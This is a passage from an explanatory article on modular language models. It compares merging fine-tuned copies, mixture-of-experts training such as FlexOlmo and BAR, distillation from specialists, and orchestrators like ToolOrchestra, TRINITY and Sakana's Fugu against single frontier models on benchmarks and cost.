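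Developers may be able to get such groups without training a new model from scratch. The researchers took the standard mixture, already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more (about 5%) with the pool rule. This version scored 42.3% on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8% with a quarter of them, a drop of 3.5 points, compared with 10 for the standard mixture.

The compute savings of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 are therefore poor evidence for the modularity hypothesis, because a standard mixture saves compute in the same way even though its experts work badly when separated. So far, groups of experts that work well alone have come from training designed to produce them, and the test was on a small model that solves about one in eight grade-school maths problems with all its experts. The memory savings would matter most in mixtures with a trillion parameters, about 70 times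 as large, but closing a gap like the one on Gen5 with extra training could also take much more compute at that size.

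## Training experts separately and joining them

A hospital that revises its drug checker every few months needs to change that part without making the rest of the system worse. This is difficult in a single network because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned earlier. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) further trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on computer code. Its average on four coding tests rose from 1.0 to 22.4, but its MMLU score fell from 57.0% to 30.0%, not much better than guessing.

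Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new, but every update then requires reprocessing a lot of data. They can instead copy the model, train each copy on one domain, and join the copies. Joining them is the hard part, as *EMO*'s trial with a fine-tuned group of experts suggested.

### Averaging the parameters

The cheapest way to join copies is to combine their parameters number by number. *Task arithmetic* takes the difference between each fine-tuned copy *W*ᵢ and the original model *W*₀, and adds those differences to the original:

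merged model = *W*₀ + λ × [(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (*W*₂ − *W*₀) + …]

If a parameter is 0.50 in the original, 0.56 in a medical copy and 0.48 in a legal copy, the differences are +0.06 and −0.02. With λ = 1 the merged value is 0.54, and with λ = ½ it is 0.52, the plain average of the two copies. The merged model is the same size as the original, so running it takes no more compute. But merging has raised this parameter even though legal training lowered it. A later method, TIES, tries to avoid such conflicts by discarding small changes, then dropping any that go against the majority direction.

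*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on models that people had published online. For each of four base models, it used 12 versions that had been fine-tuned for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. Across 16 benchmarks, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, usually by less than 1%. The methods designed to avoid conflicts did no better.

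Some combinations fail badly. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, averaged eight copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different language task. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 88.7% to 62.4%. They also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists derived from another model. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score.

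The choice of tasks mattered much more than the choice of merging method. Conflicts between parameter changes, which TIES addresses, predicted failure poorly. Differences in how the copies represented their inputs predicted it better. If two copies turn the same sentence into vectors a distance Δ apart, even the midpoint is Δ/2 from each, a squared error of Δ²/4. For vectors with *d* dimensions, Cao and colleagues derive a limit on the squared error of Δ² × *d*/[2(*d* + 1)], which is close to Δ²/2 in a large model. The error reaches this limit in the worst case, when many copies are all equally far apart, which suggests why merging gets harder as more specialists join.

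### Why the copies need a common ancestor

All of these merges used copies of one original model. Averaging two models trained separately from scratch is much less likely to work, even if both do the same job, because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary.

A tiny network might predict a risk score as 4 × temperature − 2 × blood pressure. Its first neuron passes on the temperature, its second passes on the blood pressure, and the output multiplies them by 4 and −2. Swapping the two neurons and their multipliers leaves every prediction the same. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives each neuron half of each reading and makes each multiplier 1. The merged network predicts temperature + blood pressure, so higher blood pressure now raises the score instead of lowering it.

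Real networks behave in much the same way. According to *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024), earlier researchers found that the straight line between a network and a copy with its neurons shuffled almost always passes through worse networks. Researchers can try to match the neurons before averaging, as in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), but this is much harder with narrower networks. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid the problem because their neurons start in the same order.

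*KALAVAI* tested a milder mismatch, with specialists that started from different stages of the same training run. The fused model's improvement over the base model fell from 10.4% to 9.4%. Its router also became less selective, giving the code specialist 11% of the weight on fiction, compared with almost none when the specialists shared a starting point. These effects are small, but two stages of one run are far more alike than models from two companies.

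### Keeping the experts apart

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) can keep the copies separate and combine their predictions. Each copy assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the system averages these, giving more weight to the copies that best predicted the text so far. A copy that has become bad at everything except law does little harm, because it gets little weight on other subjects. But several full models have to run for every token, and they exchange no information before their predictions are combined.

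*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) joins the separately trained copies inside the network. As Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang explain in *MixtureKit* (2025), developers turn the copies' feed-forward networks into the experts of a mixture, average the attention and other layers, and add routers. The merged model can then use different experts for each token and in each layer. It works best if developers train the whole model again, but this requires data from every domain and changes the experts after their makers have tested them. A variant, Branch-Train-Stitch, freezes the copies and trains only small layers that link them, but all the copies must fit in memory.

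### FlexOlmo and data that owners cannot share

FlexOlmo is designed for organizations that want a shared model trained on all their data but can't combine that data, such as hospitals that can't legally pool their patient records.

1. Every data owner receives the same public model, in this case one with 7 billion parameters that had trained on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. The owner makes a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen as an anchor, and only the second expert and its part of the router learn from the private data.
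3. The new expert's part of the router is a single vector. It starts as the average of *embeddings*, vectors that summarise the content of documents, taken from a sample of the private data. A token's score for the expert depends on how closely the token's own vector matches it.
4. To join the experts, the developer puts them side by side and stacks their router vectors. Nobody has to train on the combined data. An optional step adjusts the router using public documents that resemble the private ones.

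Every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen anchor, so experts from different owners also work together fairly well. In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this method and 38.8 when the experts trained without the anchor.

The full version combines the public expert with seven others trained on stand-ins for private data, such as news, code and academic papers. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge and 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues report a 41% gain over the public model, although the full version's average is only 24% higher.

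They also trained an ordinary mixture on pooled data, which is the comparison that matters for the strong version of the hypothesis. With four sets of data and equal training compute, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and the pooled mixture scored 46.3, but the pooled mixture trained on only half the data at that budget. With twice the compute, it could use all the data and scored 51.5, nearly four points more than FlexOlmo. A developer with compute to spare would therefore get a better score by pooling the data.

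FlexOlmo's clearest advantage is that developers can remove data after training. When the researchers deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else. No other expert had trained on the news collection, so deleting that expert removed the collection's influence. A developer who wants the same guarantee from a monolithic model has to retrain it without the data.

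Privacy is less certain. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths data and tried ten times to make it reproduce what followed. They recovered 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never seen the data and 1.6% from a model trained on the maths data alone. The rates are probably on the high side, because the maths expert had gone through its data three times. At 0.7%, though, 70 of 10,000 patient records could be recovered. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

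The router also leaks a little information, because an owner who shares the starting vector reveals the exact average of the private embeddings (*MetaMoE*, 2026). A second weakness is that each new expert competes only with the public expert during training. *DistMoE* (2026) argues that this puts private experts' scores on different scales, so the router can't compare them reliably. FlexOlmo partly compensates by subtracting a fixed amount from each private expert's score.

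### BAR and the later stages of training

FlexOlmo adds knowledge through further pretraining, but much of what people use a model for, such as following instructions or calling tools, comes from later training stages. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to those stages in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, and called the result BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They began with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety.

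Like FlexOlmo, BAR trains each new expert beside a frozen anchor expert that holds the original model's abilities. The layers the experts share also start out frozen, but BAR gradually unfreezes them.

1. *Mid-training* is more next-token prediction, on up to 50 billion tokens of text from the domain. All the shared layers stay frozen.
2. Fine-tuning uses example answers. BAR now unfreezes the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, because some domains need new tokens. With these layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no training in tool use. With them unfrozen it scored 46.4.
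3. Reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check. BAR unfreezes all the shared layers, because the maths expert's reward did not rise while they were frozen.
4. To merge the experts, BAR averages the different versions of the shared layers and places the four new experts beside the anchor.
5. The router then trains alone, on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all the domains.

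The maths and code experts went through every stage of training, while the tool use and safety experts needed only fine-tuning. Forgetting still occurred with separate training. When the maths expert was fine-tuned only on maths, its chat score was 15.7, compared with 40.9 when the researchers mixed in general examples. So anyone training an expert also needs general data.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
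|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Full retraining on all domains | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Retraining without the new mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
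| Averaging, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The overall score also counts knowledge and reasoning. Averaging the copies after mid-training produced a model that barely functioned, probably because mid-training makes their weights differ too much. Branch-Train-MiX had the best maths score but did much worse than BAR on code. Morrison and colleagues think its experts, which trained without an anchor, became stronger individually but harder to combine.

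The evidence for adaptability comes from two further tests. In the first, the researchers added the experts one at a time, and the overall score rose from 31.3 to 38.9, 42.3, 46.5 and finally 49.1. Adding the other three experts lowered the maths score only from 57.9 to 56.2, but that score is the average of two benchmarks that moved in opposite directions. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rose from 75.8% to 80.8%, while the score on a harder set of competition problems fell from 40.0% to 31.6%. A second evaluation of the full model gave 33.4% on the harder set, so chance explains only a little of the fall.

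In the second test, the researchers replaced the code expert with one trained using newer data and reinforcement learning. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Its chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the maths expert had a similar effect, raising the maths score by 13 points and changing the others by about one point or less. These results match what the hypothesis predicts for updates, and the researchers had to retrain only one expert and the router.

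### How fair the comparison is

The model that scored 47.8 skipped the mid-training that BAR's maths and code experts received, so BAR's lead over it is not a matched comparison. Full retraining is a closer match on data, and it scored higher than BAR overall. It led by almost ten points on code and 4.5 on chat, while BAR led by 3.6 on safety. Morrison and colleagues attribute BAR's safety lead to forgetting in single-pipeline training, where reinforcement learning on maths and code comes after safety training and erodes its effects.

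BAR is also much larger than the retrained models. Each extra expert in FlexOlmo adds about 4.3 billion parameters. BAR uses a base model of the same size, so it should have roughly 24 billion parameters, all of which run for every token. Size alone can matter a good deal. In *KALAVAI*, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the three specialists combined, beat the best specialist by 10.87%, while the fused specialists beat it by 7.72%.

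Running fewer of BAR's experts would save compute, but the score falls from 49.1 with all five active to 48.2 with four and 36.8 with three. This is surprising if the experts are independent. The maths expert and the anchor scored 55.8 in maths before merging, so two experts should be enough for a maths question, but the merged model scored 23.4 with two active. Either the router picks the wrong pair or the averaged layers no longer suit any single expert.

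The method is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, but the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. The anchor expert never changed, but the layers around it did, and the new experts also contribute to ordinary conversation. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, to 43.2, so more than half of the drop may come from the new data rather than from the modular design.

### What an update costs

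Joint retraining processes every domain's dataset whenever one domain changes, while modular training processes only the dataset that changed. If *K* domains each change once, at different times, joint retraining processes *K* datasets in each of *K* rounds, or *K*² in total, and modular training processes *K* in total. With 20 domains, that is 400 datasets against 20.

The saving depends on updates arriving one at a time. A developer who collects 20 updates and retrains once processes 20 loads, the same number as a developer who trains modules separately. Modular training therefore suits a hospital whose drug guidance changes weekly better than a company that releases one new model a year.

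Two other drawbacks reduce the saving. BAR's experts work only with their own anchor, so replacing it with a better base model means retraining all of them. Developers may want to do that often, given how fast general models have improved. The merged model also needs more computation to run. At six operations per parameter for each training token, avoiding one round of training on 50 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model saves about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. BAR's extra 17 billion parameters add about 34 billion operations for every token in use, which cancels that saving after some 62 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per question, a hospital that asks 5,000 questions a day would take 34 years to use that many tokens, though a popular chatbot would use them very quickly.

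### Routing among experts that others have made

FlexOlmo and BAR both require the people who train experts to follow a particular recipe. *MoErging* relaxes this requirement. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* uses the term for methods that learn the routing after the experts exist. The experts are often *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that modify a frozen base model and are easy to share.

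A survey of 29 such methods found four main kinds of routing. Some methods train a classifier to choose the expert, some compare the question's embedding with embeddings of each expert's training data, some set up the router without training it, and some tune the routing for one particular task. Several of the methods need access to the experts' training data, and Microsoft Research acknowledges that this removes some of the promised benefits, such as privacy. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) presents a newer method that chooses adapters by identifying the kind of task a question involves and aims to handle large, changing collections of adapters.

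An expert that performs very well alone may merge poorly. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that overtraining experts harms merging. *KALAVAI* also found that more training can hurt. The fused model's improvement over the base peaked at 17.7% when the specialists had trained for 5,000 steps, and fell to 14.7% at 20,000 steps. With the first four layers frozen, it fell only to 17.0%. Specialists that have barely changed from the base are no use either. *KALAVAI* estimates the fused model's gain over the best specialist as 0.82 × divergence − 2.72, where divergence is the specialists' average percentage improvement over the base in their own domains. This formula is only a rough guide, based on six data points, and its estimate of 10.1% for the study's main experiment is more than two points too high.

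The router can also fail to use a good expert. In one of three runs with specialists in Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, *KALAVAI*'s router sent nearly all the Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist. Perplexity on Yoruba stayed at 41.5, although the Yoruba specialist would have lowered it to 7.7.

### Specialists that disappear into one model

In 2026 several developers of large models trained specialists separately and then distilled them into a single network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that learned from more than ten specialists, each trained by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one domain. The single model, called the student, writes an answer to a prompt. At every token, a specialist in the subject gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The total loss is

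*w*₁ × KL(student, expert 1) + *w*₂ × KL(student, expert 2) + …

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from an expert's, and each *w* sets how much that expert counts.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same method with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. It explains that the student writes its own answers because a student that only copied its teachers' answers would never learn to recover from its own mistakes. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe similar procedures. Beam uses one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness and safety.

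Teams can build and test these specialists in parallel, which is a benefit of modularity, though they release a monolithic model. Nobody can delete one domain from it, and upgrading a specialist means distilling again. But the single model is much cheaper to serve, since keeping all twelve of Solar's specialists in use would take 3 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek reports that distillation largely avoids the losses caused by averaging parameters or by reinforcement learning on all domains at once. But domains can still interfere with each other. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found, at three model sizes, that a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Corrections from the instruction-following specialist varied much more than those from the maths specialist and dominated the training, so the student learned little from the maths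 specialist. Most of the improvement the researchers then achieved came from giving the instruction-following corrections less weight.

Token-level distillation also works best between models from the same family. The five specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) come from one base model and share a vocabulary, so training can compare the student's probabilities with theirs token by token. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that learning from a specialist is harder for a student when the specialist favours different next tokens.

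If a hospital buys its image reader from one company and its drug checker from another, the two models probably weren't built from the same base model. If they weren't, the hospital can't average their weights or put them behind one router layer. It has to connect them through text or structured data, unless someone trains a translator between their internal vectors.

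## Coordinating separate models

If a hospital's image reader, records system and drug checker come from different companies, another component has to decide which one handles a question and what to do with the answers. That component can work from the models' inputs and outputs alone, so it can coordinate commercial models whose parameters are private.

### From routers to orchestrators

The simplest coordinator is a router that reads a question and sends it to one model. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, trained a router called Fugu on questions with known answers. As the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains, the company ran every model in the *pool*, the set of models available to the coordinator, several times on each question and averaged the scores. A softmax might turn averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into target shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, and training adjusts the router to match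 them. When two models do almost equally well, training therefore penalizes the router little for preferring the slightly worse one. Fugu adds little delay because it chooses a model using a vector from inside a small language model, without waiting for that model to write anything.

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one only if the answer fails a check. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per question, the strong one costs 10 cents, and the cheap model gets 70 of 100 questions right. The check rejects 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. If the strong model gets 20 of those 25 questions right, the cascade gets 85 right in total and costs $3.50, compared with $10 for sending everything to the strong model. The other ten wrong answers pass the check, so those questions never reach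 the strong model. Cascades therefore work better in programming, where answers are easy to check, than in medicine.

A *judge* is a model that evaluates other models' work. Quirke and colleagues want judges to rate models in advance, so that a router could learn from the ratings when there is no answer key. A judge can also take several models' answers to each question as it comes in and pick one or merge them. The user then pays for every answer as well as for the judge.

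An orchestrator also divides the task. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, the Conductor, to write plans as three lists: the subtasks, the model assigned to each one, and the earlier answers each model receives. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and gave its answer to another model to implement.

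In *E³-Orch* (2026), a subtask starts as soon as the subtasks it depends on have finished. For the antibiotic question, the image reader and the records system could work at the same time, while the drug checker waits for the kidney results. The orchestrator then either answers or plans another round.

### How much a second model can add

Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right, and their failures are independent. Both are right on 49% of questions, exactly one is right on 42%, and neither is right on 9%. A selector that always picks the right answer when either model gives it reaches 91%. One that picks correctly in three out of four cases where only one model is right reaches about 80%, and one that picks at random gets 70%, no better than either model alone.

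If each model's accuracy is *a*, exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of questions, and the selector chooses correctly in a share *s* of those cases, then

accuracy of the pair = *a* + (*s* − ½) × *d*

So the gain from adding a second model depends on how often the two models fail on different questions and on how much better than chance the selector is, and it is zero if either of these is zero.

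| How the two models' failures overlap | Perfect selector | Right in three of four disagreements | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*d* = 42%) | 91% | 80.5% | 70% |
| Partly shared (*d* = 20%) | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Identical (*d* = 0) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A weaker second model is harder to use. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, with independent failures, only the stronger model is right on 32% of questions and only the weaker one on 12%. A perfect selector would reach 92% accuracy, but one that picks the right answer in three-quarters of the cases where only one model is right would reach 81%, barely more than the stronger model alone. If the selector were right in fewer than about 73% of those cases, using only the stronger model would be more accurate.

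An orchestrator can in principle beat even a perfect selector, because it can build a right answer from two wrong ones. On a question about a computer game, Sakana's larger system had two models work independently. One got a character's defence value wrong and the other misapplied a rule. A third model call then combined the correct parts of both attempts.

### A small model in charge of larger ones

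*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, November 2025) trained an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B. The orchestrator could search the web, run code, and call other models, including a coding specialist, two mathematics specialists, and general models such as GPT-5.

The orchestrator was trained with reinforcement learning, which compared each attempt at a task with the average of several attempts. A wrong answer earned no reward. The reward for a right answer depended on its cost, its speed, and how well the choice of tools matched the user's stated preferences. The available tools and their prices changed from task to task so that the orchestrator would not rely on a fixed set.

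The tests were Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, in which a model helps a simulated user by calling functions. Costs and times are averages over the first two tests.

| Orchestrator and what it could call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools only | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
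| Qwen3-8B, tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Trained orchestrator, tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5, basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |

Most of the small model's ability came from the models it called. Access to them raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by about 26 points before any training in orchestration. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds, largely because the untrained model had sent so much work to GPT-5. On τ²-Bench, the trained orchestrator called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps.

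GPT-5 did much worse as an orchestrator than with basic tools alone, because it delegated most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. A model that answers questions very well may not be good at choosing which model should answer them.

The accuracy lead over GPT-5 is less certain than the saving. OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which is higher than the orchestrator's 80.2, but Su and colleagues got no higher than 77.7 when they tried to reproduce that result. The orchestrator also depends heavily on its pool of models. With a set of models it had not been trained with, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, it scored 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam. It was still the best of the seven orchestrators tested with that pool.

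### TRINITY and the Conductor

Sakana AI published two coordinators in December 2025 that can draw on the same seven models. Three were commercial (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and four were open models or modes with about 30 billion parameters.

In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to coordinate other models, and trained fewer than 20,000 of those parameters. At each turn, the coordinator picks a model and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or returns it for revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after a set number of turns, usually five.

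Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with an *evolutionary strategy*. The training program makes about 32 slightly altered copies of the coordinator's adjustable numbers, tries each copy on 16 tasks, and blends the best copies into the starting point for the next round. The coordinator scored 61.5% on the programming test LiveCodeBench when trained this way, and 25.3% when trained with a basic form of reinforcement learning. One right-or-wrong result at the end of a long exchange gives very little information about which of thousands of numbers to change.

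With no limit on answer length, TRINITY scored 86.2% on recent LiveCodeBench problems over several turns, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5, the best of the models it coordinates. Limited to two turns, it scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5 alone.

The Conductor has 7 billion parameters and writes its own instructions to the workers. Nielsen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on just 960 problems. A plan the software could not read earned 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer earned 0.5, and a right answer earned 1. The Conductor learned to use about three steps per question on average, fewer for factual questions and more for programming. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same workers but did worse, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its less skilful instructions.

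Its advantage depends strongly on how much the models are allowed to write. Nielsen and colleagues report results with restricted output and with full reasoning budgets. In the restricted test, the single models' scores are the same as those reported in TRINITY, which limited each call to 4,096 tokens.

| Test | Best single model, restricted | Conductor, restricted | Best single model, full budget | Conductor, full budget |
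|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 |

On AIME, the multi-call system's lead shrinks from 20 points to 2.5 when single models get their full budget. A limit on each call favours any system that makes several calls, since a single model may have to stop before it has finished reasoning. The full-budget scores are the best reported across several sources, so they may slightly overstate the single models' performance, but they better reflect how people use them.

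Newer single models have outscored these systems. According to Sakana's own report, by June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 94.3% on GPQA Diamond, and Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The Conductor scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, and ToolOrchestra scored 37.1% on only the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Fugu

Sakana turned both designs into commercial products in June 2026. Fugu is based on TRINITY but drops the roles and only picks a model at each turn. Sakana trained it first on questions with known answers and then, using the evolutionary strategy, on long coding tasks, because some models that reason well are unreliable at editing files or responding to error messages. Fugu-Ultra is based on the Conductor and plans up to five steps. Its pool included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

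Within a Fugu-Ultra plan, each worker model sees another's results only if the plan allows it. Without this restriction, the first model to start set the direction for all the others, and their contributions became redundant.

| Test | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
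| LiveCodeBench | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Across the report's 11 tests, Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Its clearest gains were in programming. In one task, GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages, and its check suggested that the server could be reached. Opus 4.8 then found that the check had reached a different server left running by accident, and GPT-5.5 used that finding to fix the build.

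Plain Fugu did about as well on some tests but scored ten points lower than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A router that always chose Opus should have matched that score. Some of the gap may come from the software around the models, because Sakana ran Fugu with a minimal setup but, where it could, used the scores reported by the workers' developers.

Sakana also had Fugu-Ultra and three single models each run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Sakana calls the improvement consistent, but the difference is smaller than the variation between Fugu-Ultra's own three runs.

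The June models did not lead for long. In July, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported gains of up to 7.9 points after an upgrade that added newer frontier models. In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reported that Ultra v2 came first or joint first on five of eight tests, one of which is Sakana's own. On Chartography, a test of reading charts and other visual data, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Claude Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5.

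Ultra v2's pool did not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so on some tests a combination beat stronger models that it could not call. The announcement doesn't list the models in the pool. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer flagship models.

According to Sakana AI's *Pricing*, Ultra v2 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and users also pay for the tokens that the models exchange with each other. Fable 5's list prices are $10 and $50. Ultra v2 is cheaper per token, but it costs more than Fable 5 on a task where it uses twice as many input and output tokens. Fugu Max, which favours cheaper open models, costs $2 and $6.

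### Do combinations always win?

In June 2026, Andrew Trask argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that the most capable AI would from then on always be a "routed/weighted ensemble of weaker AI models" rather than any single system.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested combining models' answers in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. A panel of models answered each of 100 research tasks, and a judge merged their answers. A panel of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 69.0%, more than any single model tested.

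A simple argument for Trask's view is that whenever a company releases a better model, someone can add it to a pool, and a perfect selector would then do at least as well as the new model alone. But real selectors are not perfect. GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate to other models, and in *MoCo*, groups of models often failed to beat single ones. Outsiders also can't add a model that its developer keeps private, though the developer can combine it with others, as OpenAI did with several of its own models at the ICPC.

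The main objection is that combinations of models score higher because they make more calls. Data Science Dojo's *OpenRouter Fusion API* reports that merging several answers from Opus 4.8 alone raised its score from 58.8% to 65.5%. A panel of cheaper models scored 64.7%, which was higher than a single answer from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 but lower than the merged Opus answers. Measuring how much GPT-5.5 contributed to the 69.0% score would require a score for several merged answers from Fable 5 alone.

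Coordinating several calls to a single model can improve its results a great deal. In *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), one model acted as both manager and workers on 100 hard programming problems. Each call started afresh and passed on its plan, notes and code through shared files. All five models tested this way under the main conditions improved, by 3.6 to 25.6 points. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next rose from 84.2% to 93.0%, at a cost of $5.76 for all 100 problems. Fable 5, called once per problem, scored 90.4% and cost $61.11, though the difference in accuracy between the two could be due to chance.

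The procedure used roughly three times as many tokens as a single call, so the results don't show how the two compare at equal token budgets. It also ran the code on sample tests for 73 of the problems, which the single call could not do. But the extra tokens alone don't explain the largest gain. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 66.8% to 92.4% with the procedure, while nearly doubling the length limit on its single calls raised the score only to 70.0%. Some of those calls got stuck in loops, including one that repeated the same phrase 7,743 times.

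Xu and colleagues compared TRINITY with leading single models at equal token limits. TRINITY could make up to five calls of 4,096 tokens, so they gave each single model a limit of about five times that. They also let each model revise its own answer over five turns. TRINITY scored highest on all four benchmarks, but sometimes by a small margin. On a set of maths problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with about 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the higher limit, as inferred from the reported reduction in errors.

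In another experiment, they kept the roles and the repeated turns but sent every call to the same model, which helps separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of making more calls.

| Who answers | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 (maths) | MMLU | RLPR (general reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY, all seven models | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 only | 59.5 | 75.7 | 90.7 | 37.9 | 66.0 |
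| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 46.5 | 83.1 | 79.4 | 43.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 39.1 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 34.9 | 61.1 |

TRINITY's average is 4.5 points higher than GPT-5's. But using Gemini for MATH500 and RLPR and GPT-5 for the other two benchmarks would give an average of 69.1. About three of the 4.5 points could therefore come from knowing which model suits which kind of test, and choosing question by question would add only a little over one point. This estimate slightly overstates the benefit of the fixed choice, because it uses the scores themselves to choose the model for each benchmark.

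Using different models therefore seems to help even when the number of calls is the same, at least with the short answers and 2025 models in this experiment. The benefit is much smaller than the headline gains and doesn't guarantee that combinations will win. Sakana's Fugu comparisons don't settle the question, because every system had the same reasoning-effort setting but not the same number of tokens.

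### Generalists in the pool

Most of these workers are not specialists in the hypothesis's sense. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8 are all general models, though each is stronger in some areas. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fugu-Ultra sent most maths questions to GPT-5.5 and most chemistry and biology questions to Gemini, but either model could have attempted all of the questions.

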